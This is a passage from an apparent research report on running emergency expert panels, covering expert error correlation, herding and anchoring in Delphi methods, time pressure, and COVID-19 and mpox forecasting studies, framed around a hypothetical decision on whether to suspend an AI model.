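Performance weights are the hardest part to use at short notice. Hanea limits them to cases where organisers can score the experts beforehand on similar questions, and for a new AI hazard there may be few such questions with known answers. Writing these seed questions can also keep specialists off the panel. Two international experts helped write 15 of them for *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, a study of how an oyster parasite might spread, and neither could join the panel because they knew the answers. Losing two experts would be serious on a subject that only a dozen people understand. Aspinall estimates that past studies took between one person-month and one person-year of work in total, though special cases such as monitoring a volcano can take less.

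*Software-driven structured expert judgment* (Tadini, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2026) describes ELICIPY, a program that partly automates the questionnaires and scoring. The team used it for a Greek submarine volcano, with 20 seed questions and 64 real ones. The program makes the classical model faster, but the paper gives no new evidence on whether the weights improve accuracy. ELICIPY can also import weights from an external file, so organisers could score a group of experts before a crisis and reuse the weights during it. In the water case, those weights might come from questions about earlier software flaws. The organisers would then have to assume that the experts who had judged uncertainty well on those questions would also judge it well for a model that had just done something new.

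## Experiments on herding, anchoring and time pressure

Averaging partly cancels experts' errors because some guess too high and others too low, but it doesn't remove errors that the whole panel shares. In the water case, twenty experts might all read the same logs and briefing, and a mistake in the briefing would push all their estimates in the same direction.

### How many independent experts a panel is worth

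Suppose each expert's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r. The average of n experts then has an error variance of

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

The average of m fully independent experts would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu) quotes this formula from it. The formula gives the following values.

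| Correlation between errors | 5 experts | 10 experts | 20 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

A panel of any size is worth at most 1/r independent experts, where r is the average correlation between its members' errors. At a correlation of 0.5, five experts are worth 1.7 independent ones, and twenty are worth about two. Five experts whose errors correlate at only 0.1 are worth nearly twice as much as those twenty. So an organiser who is short of time should look for a few people with different information before inviting fifteen more who have read the same logs. Broomell and Budescu cite a similar result from Hogarth, that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation is more valuable than adding those with the best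 individual records.

r is harder to estimate for real experts. Broomell and Budescu list correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These are correlations between the experts' judgements, but the formula needs correlations between their errors. Two forecasters who both know which teams are strong will agree about most matches because they are both right. If experts' errors were as correlated as these judgements, almost any panel would be worth little more than one person.

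Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, came closer to measuring shared errors. For panels from the Delft studies, they recorded whether each expert's median was above or below the true answer to each seed question. In a dispersion study for American and European nuclear authorities, the average correlation between the eight experts was 0.55, which makes them worth about 1.6 independent experts. Five investment managers who forecast Dutch office rents had an average correlation of 0.32, which makes them worth 2.2. These figures are rough because they ignore the size of the errors, but the raw answers also suggest shared errors. All eight dispersion experts were too low on 8 of the 23 seed questions. If each had erred independently at their own usual rate, that would have happened on less than one question.

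Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of their panels, and concluded that experts may depend on one another less than many people expected. They also noticed that they rejected it more often in panels with more seed questions. They did so in 10 of the 11 panels with at least 19 seed questions, but in only 2 of the 15 with fewer. The tests with fewer questions probably failed to detect dependence that was there.

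### Why agreement raises confidence

A panel that shares its estimates can become more confident without becoming more accurate, and the reason is a piece of algebra that Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, call the diversity prediction theorem:

collective error = average individual error − diversity.

Collective error is the squared distance between the group's average estimate and the truth. Average individual error is the mean squared distance between each estimate and the truth, and diversity is the variance of the estimates. Suppose 130 utilities run the vulnerable software, and five experts see one another's estimates and each move halfway to the average.

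| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 60, 80, 100, 120, 140 | 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 |
| Average | 100 | 100 |
| Average individual error | 1,700 | 1,100 |
| Diversity | 800 | 200 |
| Collective error | 900 | 900 |

The experts are typically closer to the truth than before, so they have some reason to be more confident in their own answers. But the panel's average is just as far from the truth as it was. The range of estimates used to contain the truth and no longer does. An official who used the spread as a margin of error would have halved that margin without good reason.

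In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2008) found that participants were more accurate when they used independent opinions, but more confident when they used dependent opinions that agreed with one another.

### Whether seeing other people's estimates helps

Lorenz and colleagues tested the effect of seeing other people's answers on 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions on Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders registered in 2006. They gave five estimates for each question and earned money for every estimate within 40% of the truth, and more for closer ones. Between estimates, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, every member's past answers on another two, and no answers from the group on the other two.

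With either kind of feedback, the estimates converged strongly but the collective error did not fall significantly. Feedback also shifted the estimates so that, when twelve were sorted by size, the true answer lay about one place further from the middle. The students nevertheless became more confident than they did without feedback.

*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes an experiment in which feedback had a better result. Becker published it with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a plate of food or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. In each decentralised network, 40 people had the same number of connections and saw the average answer of the people they were connected to. Everyone answered three times, with up to a minute for each answer. Control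 groups received no feedback.

| Change from first to third answer | Decentralised networks | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of estimates | −43% | −3% |
| Average individual error | −23% | −3% |
| Error of the group median | −12% | no significant change |
| Error of the group mean | −10% | no significant change |

The mean improved because people with accurate first answers revised them less than people with inaccurate ones, which is also how Dalkey explained the gains at RAND. Part of this pattern is automatic, since inaccurate answers are usually further from the others and can move further toward them. When Becker's team controlled for that distance, the correlation between error and revision was still 0.25, down from 0.41.

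They also tried centralised networks, in which a randomly chosen member had far more connections than anyone else. Feedback did not reliably improve accuracy in these groups overall. The error of the mean fell by 43% when the central person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away.

The Zurich groups did worse than Becker's decentralised ones, but the students in them were equally connected too, since all 12 saw the same average or the same set of answers, so the shape of the network can't explain the difference. Becker attributes it to sample size, because simulations based on the Zurich data suggest that the experiment was too small to detect such gains. Becker's simulations also predict larger gains in larger groups, and an emergency panel would probably be closer to 12 people than to 40. The two teams also measured error differently.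 Lorenz and colleagues used logarithms, so half the true value counts as the same error as double, while Becker's team used ordinary distances.

The results conflict less than they first appear to. Lorenz and colleagues also report a slight fall in the collective error, and in both experiments the spread of estimates shrank much faster than the error. In Becker's decentralised networks, the spread fell by 43% and the error of the mean by only 10%, so the error grew by more than half relative to the spread. Even in this experiment, whose results favour feedback, a panel that used its final spread to describe its uncertainty would have become more overconfident.

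Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments, including these two, with 2,885 participants in total. They found that the effect of unequal influence depends on the first estimates. If a few of these are far too high, they pull the mean far from the truth, and giving extra weight to a random member usually helps because that member is unlikely to have given one of them. If the first estimates have no long tail, equal influence gives better results. An organiser can protect a panel from extreme answers more simply by using the median, which doesn't depend on who happens to get extra weight. Extreme answers distort the mean less when experts estimate probabilities, which can't exceed 100%, but a single answer of 10% still distorts it when most experts say 0.01%.

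The central person in a real meeting isn't chosen at random. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) argues that discussion itself makes some members more influential, which improves accuracy in some cases and reduces it in others, while exchanging numerical estimates has a fairly stable effect. That stability is useful in an emergency, when nobody has time to find out whether discussion would help or hurt accuracy.

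### Who changes their answer

*Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005) examined the roles of majority influence, expertise and confidence when people revise their answers. Revision makes a panel more accurate if expertise determines who changes their answer, but it only increases agreement if people change their answers because of the size of the majority.

Anonymity reduces the majority's influence but does not remove it. Becker recounts a 1955 experiment in which Deutsch and Gerard compared people who could see one another with people who answered anonymously. Both groups conformed, but the anonymous group conformed significantly less. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports a laboratory version of Delphi in which anonymous participants still influenced one another substantially, even on purely logical questions. In *Improving the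 Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright identify pressures towards consensus that remain in Delphi and warn that a panellist's confidence may reflect status more than expertise.

Confidence causes the most trouble on questions that people are likely to answer confidently but wrongly, which *Networked crowds* calls tricky questions. The groups' final accuracy depended heavily on how tricky the question was, and most of the learning came from people who had said they were undecided. In the water case, whether the model acted unaided could be a tricky question, because the logs might look conclusive to everyone except the one engineer who knows that the testing software sometimes supplies a password.

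Yes-or-no answers may make this worse. People giving numerical estimates can compromise, for example by moving from 200 to 150, but people answering yes or no can't. Becker notes that in simple models of yes-or-no opinion, any consensus usually matches the initial majority, and that confidence seems to go with accuracy only when the majority is already right. Becker knew of no experiments on how simple feedback affects the accuracy of groups answering yes or no. It is easy to ask experts for the probability that the finding is real instead, and an answer of 55% shows that an expert is effectively undecided.

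Time to reflect did little by itself to improve accuracy in experiments at RAND and in Zurich, although participants in Delphi surveys often give it as their reason for changing an answer. In Zurich, students who answered five times without feedback hardly changed their group's error.

### Anchoring on the group's figure

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun, in front of participants, a wheel of fortune they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65.

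In a Delphi, an expert's own first answer can also be an anchor. Liberman et al. (2011) mention anchoring as one proposed reason why people give too little weight to others' estimates, but note that the pull of one's own earlier judgement seems to last longer than ordinary anchoring. This pull makes panellists less likely to herd towards the group's figure, but also less likely to change their minds when another panellist has good new evidence.

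The group's average can be a very bad anchor. In the Zurich experiment, the arithmetic mean of the first estimates was too high on all six questions. The true number of assaults in Switzerland in 2006 was 9,272, but the median estimate was 4,000 and the mean was 135,051. Lorenz and colleagues chose to show the mean because students would understand it. Since most students had guessed too low, the high mean happened to pull them towards the truth, which may account for some of the slight fall in error. A few students also entered absurdly large numbers for fun, to see how far they could move the mean. Showing the median would have prevented most of this distortion.

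These results don't isolate anchoring, because the figure on the screen contained some information and a sensible person might have moved towards it. A clean test would give Delphi panels a false group figure, much as Tversky and Kahneman gave people a number from a wheel. Neither Lorenz's team nor Becker's did that, so the size of the anchoring effect in Delphi feedback is uncertain.

The worry about herding is greatest for real-time Delphi. Gnatzy, Warth and colleagues (2011), in *Validating an innovative real-time Delphi approach*, compared it with conventional Delphi and presented it as a solution to complicated facilitation and the lack of live results. But live results may let the first few answers steer the rest. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* reports harm from social influence when people answer one after another.

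The earlier panel of five, with private estimates of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%, shows how much the order could matter. Suppose each expert sees the average of the entries so far and moves 30% of the way towards it. In experiments on advice, people typically move 20 to 30% of the way towards someone else's answer.

| Order of logging in | Final entries (%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest first | 5, 9, 16, 31, 61 | 24 |
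| Highest first | 80, 52, 34, 24, 18 | 41 |
| Everyone answers privately, then moves 30% towards the mean | 13, 16, 23, 37, 65 | 31 |

With the earlier 25% threshold, the order in which the experts logged in would determine whether the model was suspended. The gap might narrow if the early experts came back to revise, but in an emergency some of them won't.

### Deadlines

Most research on deadlines concerns teams that produce something together, and little concerns estimates. Karau and Kelly (2004), in *Time Pressure and Team Performance*, point out that researchers had traditionally neglected time limits in groups. Their 1992 theory, the attentional focus model, is that time pressure makes members concentrate on whatever seems most important for finishing the task. This focus could help with a routine job but do harm when the crucial fact seems minor at first. They expect the effect to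 vary with the type of task, group structure and members' personalities.

*Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity* reviews the evidence and concludes that time pressure generally makes groups faster but lowers the quality of their work, because they explore less and rely on familiar strategies. But some researchers have found that teams do better under pressure, and others that moderate pressure works best.

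Changing a deadline partway through may do more harm than setting a short one. *Task context changes* describes two experiments, one in which the time available changed unexpectedly and another in which the workload did. In both, teams paced themselves badly after the change and their creative performance suffered. In the water case, a minister might well ask on Wednesday for the answer a day early. An organiser could prepare by collecting usable estimates before the discussion, so that an earlier deadline would shorten only the discussion.

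In experiments with weekly sessions, teams that stayed together worked faster and tended to produce better work than teams formed for a single session. This lends some support to a standing panel, whose members the organisers recruit, clear and train before an emergency. The advantage may be smaller for people who mostly fill in questionnaires alone.

These studies don't measure how much accuracy a probability estimate loses when an expert has ten minutes for it instead of a day. Becker's participants improved with at most a minute per answer, but no comparison group had longer. The creative tasks are more like listing possible responses to the attack than estimating probabilities. A team in a hurry may settle for familiar responses, so the listing step is probably the wrong place to cut time.

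### What the remedies do and how long they take

The experiments provide no timings for a working panel, so the times below are estimates. They are for twelve experts who are all available at once and five questions that have already been written.

Private first answers would take about half an hour, at five or six minutes a question. There is less direct evidence for them than their popularity suggests. Lorenz's team and Becker's both collected a private first answer in every condition, so neither team tested what happens without one. But the harm seen when people answer in sequence, the accuracy that Yaniv and colleagues found with independent opinions, and the arithmetic of the login order are enough to justify the half hour.

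There are two ways to delay feedback. Hiding the group's figures from each expert until that expert has answered adds no time, but later experts would still see more answers than earlier ones when they revise. Hiding the figures until everyone has answered gives all twelve experts the same feedback. This adds only a few minutes in a scheduled session, but if experts answer whenever they like, the panel may wait a day for the last one. There is little reason to add further time for reflection, since repeated answers without feedback did not improve group accuracy in the control groups.

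One round of feedback also seems to be enough. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports an experiment in which groups of six estimated proportions over three rounds. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first feedback and to 9.8 after the second. Collecting a second private answer would take perhaps 15 minutes, and a third would take just as long for about a tenth of the improvement.

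Reasons take longer to exchange than numbers. If each expert wrote two sentences per question, the writing might take half an hour, and an editor might need another hour to merge the sixty comments. A call would take an hour or more. Studies of whether exchanging reasons improves estimates have had mixed results. Written reasons didn't help in the RAND experiment. Becker also cites Gustafson and colleagues, who found in 1973 that discussion improved estimates significantly while written feedback did not. But the people working alone in that study answered only once, while the groups worked through the task several times, so practice may explain the gain. Becker also cites Navajas and colleagues, who found in 2018 that small groups gave more accurate estimates after discussion than large groups of independent people, and that explicit arguments were important to this result. That study didn't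 compare discussion with written reasons. An organiser with only an hour could ask for reasons only on the questions where the first answers are far apart.

The quickest way to preserve minority views is to record them. Publishing all the first answers next to the final ones takes a few minutes and keeps the wider range of answers, which in the Zurich experiment was more likely to have the truth near its centre. A dissenter could write a paragraph for the officials in another half an hour.

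Giving the minority more influence over the result is risky. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes taking account of how individual members respond to others' estimates. That fits the finding that accurate people revise their estimates less, but on a tricky question the people who hold firm may be confidently wrong. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* cites an experiment in which a committed minority of about 20% overturned the names that a group had agreed to give to images. No name was more correct than another, so the minority won by persistence alone. The questions put to Becker's centralised networks did have correct answers, and giving one person extra influence made the group much better or distinctly worse, depending on who the person was.

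None of these experiments included a vote on whether to suspend a model. Lorenz and colleagues presume that herding is even stronger on matters of opinion, where no correct answer exists, but they didn't test this. If they are right, recording the first votes matters most when the question is which action to recommend.

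## Expert forecasts collected in the first months of COVID-19

In February 2020, American health officials wanted forecasts, such as how many confirmed COVID-19 cases the country would have by the end of the week, but they had very little data. Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich, then at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, began a weekly survey of infectious disease modellers before any large computer model of the American epidemic was public. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) compares the modellers' answers with what happened.

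### Two days from question to report

Of the 72 modellers invited, 41 took part at some point, and about 19 answered in a typical week. The 13 surveys ran from 18 February to 12 May, usually with about six questions each. Of the 73 questions, 48 had answers that anyone could later check.

According to the Society of Actuaries' *Projections of COVID-19 Hospitalizations and Deaths* (2020), the experts received one set of questions on Monday 6 April, and the report came out on 8 April. The questionnaire closed on the Tuesday. The previous week's report had also taken two days. McAndrew and Reich published the reports and sent them directly to state and federal health agencies. The early surveys were a little slower. *COVID19 expert survey* (McAndrew and Reich, 2020) lists three days for the first survey and no public summary until the third survey, in early March.

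The surveys were quick partly because, unlike in a Delphi, the experts answered each survey only once and without discussion. They weren't completely isolated from one another, since when a question was repeated they could have read the published summary of the previous answers. From 9 March they also got feedback on how their earlier forecasts had turned out.

### How the pool worked and how it scored

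McAndrew and Reich needed a probability distribution from each expert so that they could combine the forecasts with equal weight. In the early surveys, the experts gave a smallest, a most likely and a largest number of cases. McAndrew and Reich turned these into a triangular distribution, which peaks at the most likely number and falls to zero at the other two. Later surveys asked for percentiles, or for the probability that the number would fall in each of several ranges.

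They scored every forecast with the *log score*, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast that ruled out the true outcome scores minus infinity. Experts who want the highest expected score should state exactly what they believe. To make the scores easier to read, McAndrew and Reich compared the probabilities themselves with those of an imaginary unskilled forecaster:

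relative skill = (probability given to the true outcome / unskilled forecaster's probability for it) − 1.

If a question has five ranges, the unskilled forecaster gives each of them 20%. An expert who gave the correct range 40% has a relative skill of 1, and one who gave it 5% has −0.75. When the experts gave smallest and largest numbers, the unskilled forecaster spread the probability evenly between the lowest and highest answers from anyone on the panel. This forecaster is harder to beat than it sounds, because its range comes from the panel's own answers.

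For weekly cases, the median expert did worse than the unskilled forecaster in each of the first five surveys and better in seven of the last eight. The pooled forecast was more dependable, ranking in the top half of the forecasts on 36 of 44 questions. Its average rank was better than that of any expert who had completed at least ten surveys.

This is partly arithmetic, because the pool's probability for the true outcome is exactly the average of the experts' probabilities. If seven experts out of ten rule out what later happens and the other three give it 30%, the pool gives it 9% and beats seven of the ten. So a pool can rank high because most of its members were badly wrong. It also can't beat the best expert on any single question. Its advantage is that nobody has to know in advance who the best expert will be. That was hard to know in these surveys, because the experts' performance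 varied so much between surveys that weighting them by past results did not significantly improve the pool.

### Cases, deaths and infections

In the first four surveys, the pool's median forecast of cases at the end of the week was on average 51% too low. In the other nine, the average difference was 2.5%. Part of this apparent improvement may be due to errors in opposite directions, which cancel out in an average like this one.

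The forecast from the survey of 16–17 March, the first of those nine, was still far too low. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) quotes the figures published at the time, which gave an 80% interval of 7,061 to 24,180 cases for 22 March. The actual count was 33,404, so the median must have been at least 28% too low. If the later paper used the same figures, the other eight medians were at least about 6% too high on average. McAndrew and Reich note that accuracy improved after the feedback began, but the experts also had much more data by April, and there was no control group without feedback.

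The pool's 90% intervals contained the true number of cases in all 13 weeks. McAndrew and Reich take this as a sign that the intervals were perhaps too wide, but the evidence is weak. If the weeks were independent, a perfectly calibrated pool would get 13 out of 13 about a quarter of the time.

Five of the surveys, from 16 March to 4 May, asked how many Americans would die of COVID-19 by the end of 2020. The median forecasts ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000, and the reported total was 336,802. All five forecast intervals (four at 90% and the last at 80%) contained that total, but they don't count as five separate successes because they all forecast the same outcome. The intervals were also very wide, with a lower limit of 6,000 deaths on 16 March and an upper limit of 1.7 million on 30 March.

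The usefulness of such a wide forecast depends on the decision. This one was clear enough for an official deciding whether to prepare for something much worse than flu. On 30 March the pool put the 10th percentile at 83,500 deaths, the median at 262,500 and the 90th percentile at 1 million. The Society of Actuaries gives 20,000 to 60,000 American deaths for a typical flu season, so the pool gave a probability of over 90% that COVID-19 would kill more people than even a bad flu season. It also gave less than a 10% chance to a total as low as 81,000, the late-March forecast of a computer model that the federal government was using.

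An official deciding how many intensive care beds to buy could not have relied on these forecasts, because 83,500 deaths and 1 million deaths call for very different numbers of beds. Choosing a single best figure was also hard, since the mean of the pooled forecasts was 566,000 deaths, more than twice the median. It is probably better to ask an emergency panel how likely the harm is to pass the level at which the decision would change. Experts who can't say how many households an attack on water utilities would cut off may still agree that the number would very probably be high enough to justify suspending the AI model.

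The panel did worst at estimating the total number of infections, which nobody could observe. In seven surveys, the experts estimated how many people had been infected, including those never tested. Their answers implied that testing had found between 6% and 16% of infections. Three of the four reconstructions that researchers made in 2021 put the number of infections much higher, and some allowed for a detection rate as low as 0.1%. For early March, the reconstructed totals were 100 to 1,000 times the experts' totals, though the gap had narrowed by the end of April. The experts' answers agreed with the computer models of the time, perhaps because the experts had relied on those models. An official could have taken this agreement as confirmation from two separate sources.

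McAndrew and Reich also asked about the effects of policy, which are closer to what officials have to decide. The experts forecast cases in Georgia, Texas and Washington three to five weeks ahead, once assuming the state loosened its restrictions and once assuming it didn't. They expected loosening to raise cases by 65% to 115%. The pool's forecasts were off by 5% to 23% for the scenario closer to what each state did, and by 54% to 76% for the other.

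These results are less impressive than they look, because McAndrew and Reich had to judge which scenario had come true. They judged that Georgia had not loosened its restrictions, because it extended a stay-at-home order for people at high risk. They also judged that Washington had not made an accelerated restart, although the state decided to reopen 25 of its 39 counties. If they had judged the other way, the forecasts for both states would have been about 75% too high. Each state followed only one policy, so the experts' estimates of how much loosening would matter remain untested.

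### Why a pool can be calibrated when its members are not

Recchia and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, ran a survey in April 2020. They recruited 140 British experts through social media and asked each for four estimates, each with a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value. The experts filled in one questionnaire without seeing anyone else's answers, so this wasn't a Delphi either.

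| Question, as of the end of 2020 | Experts' median | Later figure | Experts whose 75% range contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths in the UK | 30,000 | 75,346 | 36% |
| Infections in the UK | 4 million | 6.4 million | 40% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 4.55 | 42% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 11.8 | 57% |

The last three "later figures" are estimates. The experts' ranges contained an average of 1.8 of the four answers, compared with the three expected from a well-calibrated expert. The 2,086 members of the public who answered the same questions did much worse, and only 10% of their ranges contained the number of deaths.

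These experts may not be typical of an emergency panel. Only 19 were epidemiologists, while 65 were statisticians. The survey was informal and gave them little incentive to be careful. They also gave their best estimate before their range, an order the IDEA protocol avoids to reduce anchoring.

McAndrew and Reich's intervals always contained the number of cases, while most of these missed. The panels and questions differed, but so did what the researchers counted. Recchia and colleagues counted each expert's own interval, and McAndrew and Reich counted the pool's. Suppose four experts forecast a number of deaths, and each spreads the probability evenly over a range:

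- 10,000 to 30,000
- 20,000 to 50,000
- 40,000 to 100,000
- 80,000 to 200,000

If the true number is 75,000, three of the four experts have ruled it out. But the 90% interval of their equal-weight pool runs from 14,000 to 176,000 and contains it easily. The pool is wide because it includes the disagreement between the experts as well as the doubts of each one:

variance of the pool = average of the experts' variances + variance of their means.

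In this example, disagreement accounts for 84% of the pool's variance. The survey of 16–17 March shows the same pattern among real experts. The modellers also forecast the number of cases on 29 March, and for 15 of the 18, the true count was above the highest figure they had thought possible.

Anything that makes experts agree without informing them will therefore make the pooled forecast worse. If the four experts saw the group's average and each moved their range halfway towards it without widening the range, the pool's standard deviation would fall from about 50,000 to about 31,000. The surveys had a single round, which preserved the disagreement, whether or not McAndrew and Reich intended this. Pooling can't help when all the experts are wrong in the same direction, as they were about infections in early March.

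A wide pool can also score worse than a single number. Recchia and colleagues pooled their experts' ranges and scored the result with the continuous ranked probability score. Lower is better, and a forecast that names one number with certainty scores the distance between that number and the truth. For UK deaths, where the experts were most wrong, the pool scored 24,301, while the experts' median of 30,000, treated as certain, would have scored 45,346. On the other three questions, where the experts were nearly right, the pool did worse than the median would have. For deaths per 1,000 infections in the UK, for example, it scored 3.5 against 2.3. Officials can't know in advance how close the experts are, so they can't know whether a wide pool will help.

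The choice of experts may matter as much as the method of combining their forecasts. Recchia and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which the experts who most often advised policymakers and spoke to the media were also the most overconfident. They also cite Mandel and Barnes, who found that intelligence analysts were underconfident across more than 3,500 forecasts, possibly because the analysts were accountable for them. If accountability is the reason, telling panellists that someone will score their answers is an easy step that could reduce overconfidence.

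### Seventeen models in two rounds

One COVID-19 project did use rounds and discussion, but with teams of modellers instead of individual experts. *Harnessing multiple models for outbreak management* (Shea, Runge and colleagues, 2020) proposed a modified Delphi in which teams would run their models independently, compare anonymous results in a structured discussion, and then run the models independently again. The teams would not have to agree. The Multiple Models for Outbreak Decision Support project tried this in summer 2020 with 16 teams and 17 models, according to *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023).

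The teams considered when an imaginary American county of 100,000 people should reopen its non-essential workplaces. The county had recorded 180 cases and six deaths by 15 May 2020. For each of four policies, every model produced a probability distribution for infections, deaths, peak hospital use, the chance of a new outbreak and the number of days workplaces stayed closed. The organisers then averaged the distributions, weighting each team equally.

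| Policy | Median infections, compared with reopening at once | Median days closed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay closed for six months | 82% lower | 184 |
| Reopen when daily cases fall to 5% of their peak | 66% lower | 129 |
| Reopen two weeks after the peak | 46% lower | 96 |
| Reopen at once | – | 0 |

The models' estimates of how many people would catch the virus if the county reopened at once varied widely, but every model projected the most infections under that policy. The models' rankings of the other policies also mostly matched, though less so for the chance of a new outbreak. Like the experts' forecasts, the individual models' projections were overconfident, typically showing less than half the uncertainty of the pool. Shea, Runge and colleagues had noted that forecasts also varied widely in the 2014 Ebola outbreak, but that modellers who aimed to minimise cases largely agreed on the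 best intervention.

A model's ranking of policies can be more reliable than its estimates of their effects, because many errors affect all the options alike. A model that makes the virus twice as infectious as it is will overestimate infections under every policy, but the order may not change. In this project, though, the options were four degrees of the same measure, so almost any model in which people infect one another at work will favour a longer closure for preventing infections. Shea and colleagues did not expect such consistent rankings, because the effects of closures were so uncertain at the time, but a model that reversed the order would have been more surprising.

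A private warning, a patch and a suspension of an AI model work in different ways, so an error about one may not apply to the others. Experts' rankings of them may well be less consistent than the models' rankings of the closures. Even a firm ranking doesn't settle what to do. When the teams ranked the four policies by days closed, the order was exactly reversed. To choose between them, an official has to know how many infections each extra day of closure prevents, and the models' estimates of such numbers differed.

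Shea and colleagues could check the projected deaths only for the closed policy, the most cautious one. In 84 real counties of about the same size that had stay-at-home orders, the median number of deaths over the six months was 48, and half of the counties had between 27 and 71. The pooled forecast had a median of 73 and an interquartile range of 12 to 228. This is a decent match, but it can't confirm the ranking of the policies.

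The discussion was useful mainly for finding misunderstandings. In the first round, the teams disagreed even on how many days workplaces would be closed under the policy of keeping them closed. Some answered 184, counting from the start of the forecast, while others answered 228 or 244, counting from the stay-at-home order or the declaration of a state of emergency. In the second round they all answered 184. The teams also found that one policy, reopening when cases fell to 1% of the peak, never took effect in several models, so the organisers changed the threshold to 5%. These changes made the answers comparable, but the comparison with real counties used only the final results, so it does not show whether the changes also made the projections more accurate.

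The exercise took about seven weeks. The organisers invited teams at the end of May, and the first results were due about two weeks later, on 15 June. The discussion was on 24 June, and the teams then had 18 days to submit their second results by 12 July. The organisers presented a preliminary analysis on 17 July. The median team spent 64 hours of staff time, and one spent 1,000. A later project, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, shortened the interval between emergency projections for the Omicron variant to just over two weeks.

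That is still too slow for a Friday deadline, but much of the time went on adapting and running models, which a panel of experts would not have to do. Shea and colleagues suggest that officials who can't wait could act on the first-round results and treat them as provisional. They also argue that the second round saves time, because organisers can't foresee every way people will misread a question and would otherwise have to fix the misreadings one by one.

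### Mpox in 2022

McAndrew tried a faster and more open format when mpox, then called monkeypox, began to spread in Europe and North America in May 2022. Within two weeks of the first reported case in London, his team had posted questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. *Early human judgment forecasts of human monkeypox, May 2022* (McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues, 2022) reports 686 predictions from the first five days. Users could see the crowd's current forecast and change their own at any time, much as in a real-time Delphi. They were not a panel of experts, however, and only one of the disease modelling specialists the team emailed reported taking part.

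*Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) scored 1,275 forecasts from 442 people. As with COVID-19, most people underestimated the size of the outbreak. In the first five days, the crowd gave a 56% chance that the United States would have 10 to 100 cases by 1 July and a 37% chance of 100 to 1,000. Asterisk's *Modeling the End of Monkeypox* puts the count at 563 on 3 July.

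The equal-weight pool still beat three statistical models at two to eight weeks ahead, but at one week ahead it lost to a model that assumed no change from the latest count. The models were deliberately crude, so this was a weak test. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* describes tougher tests from earlier studies, in which people beat an ensemble of models on COVID-19 cases in Germany and Poland but did worse on deaths. Deaths follow cases after a delay, which probably makes them easier to model. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reports that restricting the human forecasts to self-declared experts did not change this pattern.

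McAndrew and colleagues suspect that anchoring made the mpox forecasts too low, because each person's most likely number tended to follow the latest reported count. But the count was also real evidence, like the group averages in the Zurich experiment, so following it doesn't prove anchoring. When an outbreak is growing fast, a forecast that stays close to the latest count will be too low whether or not anchoring is the cause.

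The crowd's intervals were wide partly because, for some questions, people drew their forecasts on a logarithmic scale, on which the distance from 10 to 100 is the same as the distance from 100 to 1,000. A curve that looks modest on this scale has a very long upper tail in ordinary numbers. That tail often included the true value, which improved the scores, but the forecasters may not have intended it to be so long. The website also didn't let them give any value a probability of zero. A week before the deadline for the question about Canada, the crowd still gave a 10% chance to a total of 38 cases or fewer, although Canada had already reported 260. An organiser can prevent this by ruling out impossible values before anyone answers.

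Metaculus users also forecast whether the World Health Organization would declare an international emergency before the end of the year, which the statistical models could not do. Their median was above 80% when the question opened, about 25% four days later, and around 40% in the three weeks before the declaration on 23 July. One event can't show which of these figures was the most reasonable, but an official checking the forecast would have thought a declaration likely on the first day and unlikely on the fifth.

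## Clinical and government advice agreed during COVID-19

Many rheumatology patients take drugs that suppress the immune system, and in March 2020 nobody knew whether they should stop taking them if they caught COVID-19. A trial would have taken too long, so professional societies asked panels of specialists to agree on advice. Several panels published the dates of their work, which show how fast organisers can run a consensus procedure when they are in a hurry.

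### How long the panels took

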